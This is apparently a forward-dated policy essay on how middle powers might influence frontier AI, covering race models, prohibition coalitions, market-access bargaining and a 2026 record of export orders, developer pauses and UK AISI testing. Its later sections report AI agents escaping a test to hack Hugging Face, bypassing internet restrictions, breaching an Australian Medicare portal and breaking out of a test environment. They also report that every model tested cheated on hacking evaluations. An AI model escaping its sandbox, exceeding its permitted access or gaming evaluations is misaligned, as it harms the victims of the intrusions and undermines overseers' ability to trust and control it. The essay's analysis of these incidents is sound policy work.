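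Developers also advertise their own test scores and sell access to their models, so rivals probably learn little from a published comparison of released models. Results for unreleased models are more sensitive. An institute could reduce the risk by keeping those results confidential while publishing its methods, along with any weaknesses the developer has already fixed, but outsiders would then find it harder to check its work. Armstrong and colleagues similarly argue that secrecy between teams can make it harder for them to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

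The model also leaves out bystanders, such as middle powers without a frontier developer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster, which assumes that the disaster hurts them all equally. If most of the harm fell on people in other countries, the racers would have less reason for caution than the model suggests.

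### Whether the racers want to race

Later papers differ on how far self-interest pushes states to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from a standard result about investment, that a rational player waits if a mistake would be costly and irreversible. A large advantage for finishing first weakens the reason to wait. The paper finds that when a catastrophe would hit all the players, they race however large the catastrophe would be. This may be because a state that holds back is still exposed to its rival's mistakes.

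*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would prefer to hold back if it believed the other would too, but races because it isn't sure. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium.

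A middle power would need different tools depending on whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance won't help, so outsiders have to make racing less attractive. In a trust dilemma, reliable evidence that the other side is holding back might be enough, and a third country with good testers could help provide it. Which dilemma they are in depends on what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe, which the models can't determine. A leader who expects to control a superintelligence sees a huge advantage in building it first, while one who expects to lose control of it has no reason to hurry.

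### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that fear can restrain the leading states even if they don't trust each other much. A state that tries to dominate the others through AI may lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to threaten its rivals' survival. Either way, its rivals have reason to sabotage the project. They could degrade a training run with covert cyberattacks or attack the data centre itself. Since each state expects this response, none dares to make an outright bid for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claims that it already describes the position of the "AI superpowers".

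Middle powers have only a small part in this deterrence. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, likewise summarises the argument as a forecast about what great powers will fear. Other states contribute mainly to a separate goal, nonproliferation, because every country has an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. They can track chip shipments, prevent smuggling and protect model weights from theft.

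The mechanism does not strictly require a superpower, since a smaller state with a capable cyber service might also be able to sabotage a training run. But that state would have to survive the retaliation, and most of the middle powers with the necessary skills rely on the United States for defence or intelligence. They could more realistically help make deterrence less dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend transparency into data centres so that rivals don't attack out of mistaken fear, and a country that both sides trust might help with inspections. They also want states to manufacture high-end AI chips at home to avoid depending on Taiwan, which would reduce middle-power influence by weakening Taiwan's position, one of the strongest any smaller economy holds.

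The threat of sabotage may also be less reliable than the theory needs. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define thresholds for escalation, signal intentions and watch rival projects. States may also decide not to act. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

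### A coalition to prohibit superintelligence

The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI have developed the most ambitious plan for the states that this kind of deterrence leaves out. Their earlier work, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, considered what would happen if nobody coordinated to prevent dangerous AI development. Middle powers would lose diplomatic leverage as companies in the superpowers automated large parts of their economies. Unable to compete seriously or stop the race alone, they might resort to what the organisations call the "Vassal's Wager", allying with a superpower and hoping that it respects their sovereignty after it wins. They would also depend on the superpower to avoid a catastrophe, and would have little control over whether it did.

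*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a binding agreement as the alternative. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and limit imports of AI services from them. The agreement would set red lines for AI research, each with a penalty. As a country crossed more of them, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally total economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Members would impose each penalty together, so that any retaliation would fall on the whole group.

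The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, they would have no obligations under it, so no country would have to confront a superpower almost alone. Rich democracies would find the population requirement harder to meet. The EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have fewer than 800 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's total, so they would need India or several other populous countries. Conjecture and ControlAI expect trade restrictions to make membership more attractive as the coalition grows. Eventually one superpower might join to gain an advantage over the other, leaving the last holdout isolated.

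*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also calls for a halt but starts with the United States and China. It treats them as essential because most frontier development takes place there, and says that together they could bring in or suppress other developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team wrote the agreement, argues that a halt could work without some countries as long as its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. The leading AI chip designer and the largest cloud companies are American, so a coalition with that much control would almost certainly need the United States.

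Leicht credits Conjecture and ControlAI with an "admirably honest account" of what prohibition would take, but thinks they have shown why it won't happen. Each member could gain by leaving, since the United States could reward it with access to frontier models or relief from penalties. The strategy also has no points at which a government could settle for less. The members would have very different politics, which makes such a large commitment hard to sell. He thinks advocates of international prohibition still have to explain how it would come about.

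The 20% rule partly answers the first objection, because it protects countries from being the first to join, but it does much less to stop them from leaving later. Acting together spreads the retaliation across members, but Washington could still offer one of them a private exemption, and a country that accepted would escape both the penalties and the cost of the embargo. The coalition could threaten to sanction the defector, but might not want to lose another trading partner.

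Timing is another serious weakness. Conjecture and ControlAI accept that even complete economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach. Trade penalties are therefore most likely to work early, when few governments are alarmed enough to accept the economic losses. If governments wait until the danger is obvious, only more extreme measures may be left.

One country could not start the process by example either. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on a meeting in Ottawa where a policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause. The adviser took this as a reason to build a coalition. Another participant, who had recently visited California, said that some people at the leading developers wanted middle powers to step in because they did not trust the American government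 to act in good faith. This claim is second-hand and anonymous, but if it is true, a coalition might find more sympathy inside the companies than in Washington.

### Bargaining for access or adapting to AI

In a plan written for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence and asks how other democracies can avoid being at their mercy. He suggests that these democracies use their leverage over the United States, which needs their help to compete with China.

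The first stage is to keep as much economic and military leverage as possible. Middle powers would host data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models, invest in the companies that make them and use the models widely, so that cutting them off would be expensive. They would support American foreign policy but keep the option of siding with China if Washington denied them access. Ultimately they would have to threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States. Davidson also suggests a right to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

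The second stage is a backup in case leverage runs out. Middle powers would first demand a slowdown, which Davidson thinks the United States may refuse. They would then insist that any American superintelligence refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. In his optimistic case, Washington gives up little by agreeing, because it could still become very rich and meet its security needs. In his pessimistic case, the promise would bind only if the United States could never retrain, replace or switch off the system, so Americans would have to hand military and political power to an AI permanently. The promise would also be very hard for outsiders to verify, since they would have to predict who would win a struggle between the AI and the people trying to overrule it.

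The plan mainly aims to protect sovereignty, and it could make the technology more dangerous. If middle powers moved chips from the leader to the runner-up, they would narrow the gap between the two. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, the leader would then take fewer precautions. Davidson concedes that a world with several strong powers may see more reckless racing, but he also thinks stronger middle powers might be able to press the United States and China to slow down.

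Leicht thinks middle powers should mostly give up trying to steer frontier development from outside and concentrate on adapting to it. He and Ball think adaptation is the one race that middle powers could lead. In his interview with Reed, Leicht says adapting requires flexible labour markets, so that people can move into work that AI still does badly. He warns that countries that lock workers into their current jobs could face mass layoffs when their companies fail.

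In his essay on AI safety, Leicht makes a separate case for this approach, aimed at people whose main concern is severe risk. Middle powers may suffer some of the earliest and worst misuse, because their defences lag and their populations are rich enough to attract criminals. A European government that can't control an American model still has reason to pay for better defences against it. Leicht also worries that countries left behind economically might start conflicts, or that those with a place in the chip supply chain might use it as leverage in desperation. He calls that "economically suicidal" but accepts that the leverage is real.

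This is a strong argument for resilience, which a government could build whatever other countries do, but a weaker one against trying to influence developers. Leicht replies that the two efforts compete for the same scarce people and money, and that advocates lose credibility at home when they ask a country to use its leverage for a global cause. He may well be right about a campaign for prohibition. It's less obvious that a small testing institute, which also helps its own government understand the threats it faces, uses up much of those resources or that credibility.

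Leicht also advises on Astralis Foundation's call for proposals, which takes a more hopeful view. Astralis expects someone to build AI that can automate AI research within a decade, almost certainly in the United States or China. It still sees several roles for middle powers, including independent evaluation and neutral verification of agreements. It argues that middle powers have already made AI safer, citing the EU's AI Act, the British model for safety institutes and a research agenda that Singapore agreed with scientists from the United States, China and elsewhere. These all exist, but that doesn't show that any developer made a different decision because of them. Astralis is offering about $10 million to people who want to work on these questions, so its document argues that the work is worth trying and doesn't report results.

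### A price for market access

Under LaForge and Orr's plan, a coalition of middle powers would admit to its markets only companies that accept testing before release and independent audits, which is much less restrictive than a ban. According to PYMNTS, the plan also calls for governments to share testing facilities and set up a common system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want an agreed agenda ready for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027, and note that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for greater coordination and an international AI agency. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* had earlier suggested tying market access to global safety standards.

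To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the coalition's customers supply 25% of a developer's revenue, and the required testing would cost the developer 4% of its revenue. The US government objects, and with probability r the coalition gives way and admits the model untested. A developer that refuses the tests can expect to lose 0.25(1 − r) of its revenue. It should comply if that is more than 0.04, which means r is below 0.84. Even a coalition with a 70% chance of backing down would get its tests, because the expected loss from refusing would be 7.5% of revenue.

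Now suppose the coalition demands a halt to development that would cost the developer 50% of its revenue. Refusing costs at most 25%, even if the coalition is certain to stand firm, so the developer refuses at any r. In general, the highest workable r is 1 minus the cost of the demand divided by the coalition's share of revenue:

| Coalition's share of revenue | Demand costs 1% | Demand costs 4% | Demand costs 10% | Demand costs 50% |
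|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.75 | Refused |
| 25% | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.60 | Refused |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Refused | Refused |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.20 | Refused | Refused |

The tests themselves would probably cost far less than 4% of annual revenue. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimated that a good set of evaluations cost about $235,000, or 0.3% of the cost of training GPT-4. Testing has surely become more expensive since then, but for a company with $20 billion in annual sales, 4% would be $800 million, more than 3,000 times Wilson's figure. A delay could more easily cost that much. A developer that lost all its sales for two weeks would lose about 3.8% of its annual revenue. But it could keep selling its previous model, so it would lose less unless customers left for a rival.

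The developer would also lose less profit than revenue, because it would no longer pay for the computers that served those customers. If these savings offset 10 of the 25 percentage points, refusing would cost at most 15% and the limit on r would fall from 0.84 to 0.73.

A more serious problem is that r probably depends on the demand. Leicht expects developers to enlist the US administration whenever a foreign rule becomes too burdensome, and told Reed that Washington could respond to an unwelcome AI project with tariffs on unrelated goods or by withdrawing intelligence cooperation. It could respond to a demand on developers in the same way. At r = 0.5, a developer would accept a demand that cost it 10%, because refusing would cost 12.5%. But if a demand that heavy led to more American pressure and raised r to 0.7, refusing would cost only 7.5%, and the developer would refuse.

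If a single departure would end the coalition, adding members also makes it more fragile. Suppose each member is equally likely to leave and decides independently. To keep r below 0.84, each member's chance of leaving must be below about 31% in a coalition of five and about 17% in a coalition of ten. A coalition whose other members carried on after a departure would be much sturdier, since the developer would still lose most of the market. LaForge and Orr's proposal would therefore be safer if each country wrote the conditions into its own law and did not make them depend on what the others did.

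The calculation leaves out the coalition's own losses. If the coalition excludes the best model, its companies and hospitals have to use a weaker one, which gives its governments a reason to back down even without American pressure. The calculation also leaves out competition between developers, which would help the coalition because a company that refused the tests could permanently lose its customers to one that accepted them. But the developer of an open-weight model may earn almost nothing in these countries and so have little to lose. The US government could also make the decision for the company, as it did with its export order in June 2026.

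Compliance would not necessarily make a model safer everywhere. A developer might build a separate version for the coalition's market, though Leicht thinks that would be impractical and that conditions on sale would in effect regulate development. A company could also keep its most capable model for its own researchers and use it to build the next one. Conditions on sale wouldn't cover that model, so the company could lose control of it without the coalition's testers ever having seen it.

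## Who decided to release, delay or stop frontier models

In June 2026, an American export order led Anthropic to withdraw its best models worldwide. The order was one of at least ten public decisions that year to restrict, delay or stop frontier models, or to promise new controls on them. These decisions are the most direct evidence of who can hold a model back and what persuades them to do so. The last column of the table shows only whether public accounts name a body outside the United States and China as even a partial cause, which is a lenient test.

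| Date (2026) | Decision | Who took it | On what information | Outside body named as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Anthropic | The model's hacking ability | None, though Britain's institute tested it |
| 12 June | Bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | A reported way past Fable 5's safeguards | None |
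| 26 June | Limit another developer's new models to trusted partners at first | The developer, at the US government's request | A preview of the models' capabilities | None |
| July–August | Pause some training for two weeks and hold the largest planned run | OpenAI | The Hugging Face breach and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model | None |
| Late September | Pause training of the most capable models | OpenAI | Agents that got round internet restrictions or probed US government sites | None |
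| Late September | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Safety concerns among its own researchers | None |
| 29 September | Agree voluntary controls in the White House Accord | President Trump and six companies | Rising concern after the summer's incidents | None |
| October | Propose a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure | China's Ministry of Commerce | The risk of cyberattacks | None |
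| Autumn | Reduce models' hacking abilities or withhold their weights | Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba | Possible misuse and the proposed export ban | None, though Britain's institute had tested a Moonshot model |
| 30 November | Delay training of the next model until January | Anthropic | Its own view of its security and safeguards | None |

### The June export order

Anthropic had voluntarily restricted a model before the government stepped in. It kept Claude Mythos Preview out of general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive security work, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. There seems to be no public list of the governments with access. Britain's institute tested the model, but permission to test it did not by itself permit Britain to use it to defend its networks. Any other government that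 wanted to use Mythos Preview had to persuade Anthropic, an American company, to grant access.

In June Anthropic launched two newer models, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for partners in its Glasswing programme. Within days, on 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it suspended access for everyone. The Express Tribune reported in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* that Amazon's cloud service withdrew the models in every region.

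The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic says officials told it verbally about a technique that amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, a demonstration of the technique found a few minor, known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) relays a more alarming account from press reports, in which an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way to unlock the model's ability to discover unknown flaws and write working attacks. Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate, because Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down and the government did not publish its evidence.

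The Commerce Department relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate export regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when its products might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department often sends such private letters to companies that sell chip-making equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad.

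Mayer Brown points out that the order was new in two other ways. It treated an AI model itself, rather than the model's weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, although the department had concluded in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to grant the power that the department seemed to assume it already had. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it went beyond the law.

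On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said these users, the first customers to regain access, were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The department ended the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Foreign users had been without access for 18 days.

The order also shows that good test results can offer little protection. In the weeks before the launch, the American government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The Commerce Department still acted, based on other information, and made no exception for allies who had helped with the tests.

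The US government could also influence releases without issuing an order. On the day of the second letter, another developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, announced that it had shown its new models to the government and would release them first to a small group of partners at the government's request. It called this a short-term step. The developer may not have felt entirely free to refuse, since it had just seen Anthropic lose its best products overnight.

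### OpenAI's pauses

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and four other services that Fortune (2026) does not name. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. METR, an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test scored them.

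OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in research that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these decisions to the Hugging Face breach and to preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", a threshold for dangerous hacking ability in its safety rules.

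These pauses were partial, since smaller training runs continued, but they had practical effects. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Staff must normally stop an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. But OpenAI set the threshold, judged whether Astra had reached it and decided when each piece of work could resume, with no formal role for any outside body.

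OpenAI paused again in late September. The Press Trust of India, drawing on the company's report, linked the pause to an agent that had bypassed internet restrictions during training on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Within days OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its flagship. KTVU attributed that decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers and said the company wanted to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour.

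The September pause came within days of the Australian prime minister's announcement that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. Neither news agency gave Australian anger as the reason for the pause, though the embarrassment may have added to the pressure.

### Anthropic's delay and the White House Accord

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start training its next frontier model in January instead of November. He said no incident had prompted the delay, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment (making a model behave as people intend). It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and was moving over 100 more employees to safety and security work.

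Anthropic also held back the general release of some advanced models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. After training a more capable model, the company will now wait 14 days before using it to help build later ones. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models and to let regulators block training as well as release. Such a law would cover models that a company keeps for its own researchers, which are not covered by conditions on sale. For now, Anthropic decides how long its six-week delay lasts. Amodei said he could extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

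The White House Accord of 29 September left most decisions about releasing, delaying or stopping frontier models with the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, signed a one-page document promising internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to review the audits. President Trump called the promises "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that there is no formal way to enforce them. A presidential order in June had set up a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a turn away from closer government scrutiny.

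After meeting officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January. If the auditors are competent and free to report what they find, the Accord could improve safeguards everywhere the models are sold. Other governments had no recorded part in setting its terms.

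The US government also has stronger tools than the Accord. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating several leading developers, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents.

### Decisions in China

Chinese developers also showed restraint in 2026, mostly by limiting what their models could do rather than by slowing down. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some hacking functions from Hy4 before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the latest version of Qwen, its main model, without the weights. These changes followed the Commerce Ministry's October proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

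Beijing appears to have strong influence over these companies, but that doesn't fully explain their decisions. In August, two months before the ministry published its draft, Z.AI reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights. Tencent's chief AI scientist also gave his own reason, that models were close to being able to do real harm.

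Britain may have had some influence on Moonshot. In a UK AISI test, the company's Kimi K3 broke out of its testing environment, and researchers said the model lacked cybersecurity controls. Moonshot then reduced the offensive abilities of its next version. It could have been responding to the British result, Beijing's draft or both, and the order of events doesn't show which.

Beijing's draft would also let the government restrict overseas use of any language model it considers "world-leading". That would make Chinese open-weight models a less reliable fallback for middle powers that lose access to American ones.

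Few Chinese developers seem to want a general slowdown. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that Chinese developers released 16 models in one month while Amodei was urging restraint. One DeepSeek engineer rejected a slowdown because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

The clearest delays in China came from American actions. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites unnamed sources for this. They also expect the new American chip rule to push the launch into 2027. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad and expects the gap between its major releases to grow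 from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. It has been looking for more computers to rent in Europe. European governments could in principle decide whether to allow this, but the American rule also covers US chips in overseas data centres.

### The Medicare portal

Australia had no power over any of these decisions, but its dealings with OpenAI are unusually well documented, partly because the government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

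Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent then found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information.

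Nobody in the Australian government noticed the breach. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August while reviewing billions of past runs, but waited another four weeks to report it. The company emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, and staff first saw it a day and a half later.

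Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident low-impact and took the website offline that evening. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, contacted OpenAI the next day. Australia's AI Safety Institute, founded early in 2026, played no part in finding the breach or in the first response. It learned of the breach only on 19 September, the same day as the prime minister's office. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity had been concentrating on fixing the flaw and meant to contact the institute the following week. An adviser to the minister wanted the institute told by the Monday because "we will get asked when they were advised".

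Officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The head of cybersecurity could not give the company orders, so he said he would seek its agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government responded with a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents, a forensic investigation, and a plan to move the data to a newer, better-protected website. The government had the power to take all these steps itself, and they probably made its systems safer.

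On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. It had also warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

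Kwon also said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties even when it had only partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, the week before, the company had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Kwon said that OpenAI would support a law requiring companies to disclose such incidents. The Australian government is considering such a law and plans AI safety legislation in 2027.

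This change comes fairly close to meeting the test for counterfactual influence. OpenAI changed its practice after the dispute, and Kwon gave the Australian experience as a reason. But Australia was not the only cause. Kwon attributed the 48-hour warning to real-time monitoring, which OpenAI had begun to expand in August after the Hugging Face breach. By 18 September, before Albanese spoke publicly, the company had also set itself deadlines for disclosing incidents.

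The change also concerns what OpenAI tells its victims, not which models it trains or releases. Australia could investigate its own systems, publicly demand an explanation and threaten to legislate, but it had no inspectors at OpenAI, no right to see the company's records and no power to stop the training that had produced the agent. By contrast, the US government had removed two models from the market in one evening in June.

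### Companies, capitals and private influence

American companies made five of the ten decisions in the table without any recorded government instruction. The US government made one and helped shape two more, and Chinese companies or officials made the other two. This supports the claim that the great powers decide, if that means a few American companies and the US government, which can overrule them. It gives weaker support to the claim that competition between the United States and China settles everything. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down while Chinese developers kept releasing models, which would be surprising if that competition left no room for restraint.

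Competition with China still seems to limit how far they will go. KTVU quotes Amodei's view that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are usually six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. But he also says that only a few months often separate the leading American companies from each other. On those figures, a delay would put Anthropic at greater risk of losing ground to American rivals than to Chinese ones, and an agreement among American developers might allow more time than one between the American and Chinese governments.

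The last column of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because it can include only what somebody chose to make public. The Commerce Department did not publish its June order, and the public learned of it from Anthropic. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May, but KTVU reports that Google disclosed this only in September, after a newspaper asked. A conversation between a testing institute and a developer is much less likely to become public than a government order or a break-in. Private pressure from American officials could also stay hidden, so secrecy is no reason to think the table understates middle powers' influence more than American influence.

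A successful test might also not appear in the table. Suppose British testers had found a serious weakness in Fable 5 in May and Anthropic had fixed it before the launch. The public would have seen an ordinary release on the planned date, and neither side would have had much reason to disclose the weakness.

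## What Britain's institute tested, and what changed as a result

Britain should offer the best evidence of whether middle powers influence frontier models through testing. By early 2024, UK AISI had begun testing models before their release. It also publishes enough of its results for outsiders to compare them with what developers did next.

### Money, staff and powers

Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* calls UK AISI the best-funded agency of its kind. It says the British government gave the institute £240 million in 2025 and that the institute spends about £66 million a year. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that ministers promised another £120 million in October 2026. That would cover almost two years of spending at the current rate.

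The institute recruited early from organisations with AI expertise. By February 2024 it had hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and by May its technical team had more than 30 researchers, according to AISI's own updates. This supports the suspicion that Britain's success owes something to having a large AI laboratory in London.

Ministers narrowed the institute's remit in February 2025 and replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's subjects, and excludes bias and freedom of speech.

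UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model or delay a release. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft that covers tests of safeguards and dangerous capabilities.

### How a government evaluation runs

An evaluation starts with the developer's permission, and the developer decides which version of the model the testers get and for how long. Before a release, testers usually get a checkpoint, a snapshot of a model that may still change. Checkpoints of the same model can differ greatly. In spring 2026, UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated attack, and the newer one succeeded twice as often.

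The testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, which evaluators call elicitation. A model that refuses to attack a network looks harmless even if it has the skill, so developers let UK AISI switch off their classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous activity. The testers also give the model software tools and a large number of tokens, the small chunks of text that it reads and writes. Mythos Preview could use 100 million tokens in each attempt at a simulated attack, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that it was still making progress when it reached that limit. An attacker who paid for more tokens might therefore get further than the testers did.

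The next step depends on what the testers want to measure. To measure capability, they set the model a dangerous task and see whether it succeeds. To measure propensity, they give it a legitimate task and watch for harmful behaviour that nobody requested. To measure safeguards, they leave the protections on and time how long experts take to get round them.

Hacking tests are the easiest to score, because the testers hide a piece of data called a flag and the model either finds it or doesn't. But a model can find the flag by cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that UK AISI searched the records of its hacking tests for forbidden shortcuts and found some from every model. When the testers asked about these actions, the models' answers described them as wrong less than half the time. The institute used another AI model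 to look for the cheating and may have missed some, so a score is weak evidence of skill until someone has checked how the model got it.

UK AISI sends its findings to the developer, which may summarise them in the model's system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. UK AISI often publishes its own account as well, sometimes weeks later. British ministers may learn the findings sooner. In late 2026 the prime minister saw one set of results before he gave a statement on keeping AI under human control, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The public saw them the day after the statement.

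### Attacks on simulated networks

UK AISI's best-known hacking tests use cyber ranges, or simulated computer networks. In "The Last Ones", a model has to take over a company's network in 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish, in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI later gave GPT-5.5's score as three of ten.

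| Simulated network | Model | Runs in which it finished |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
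| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

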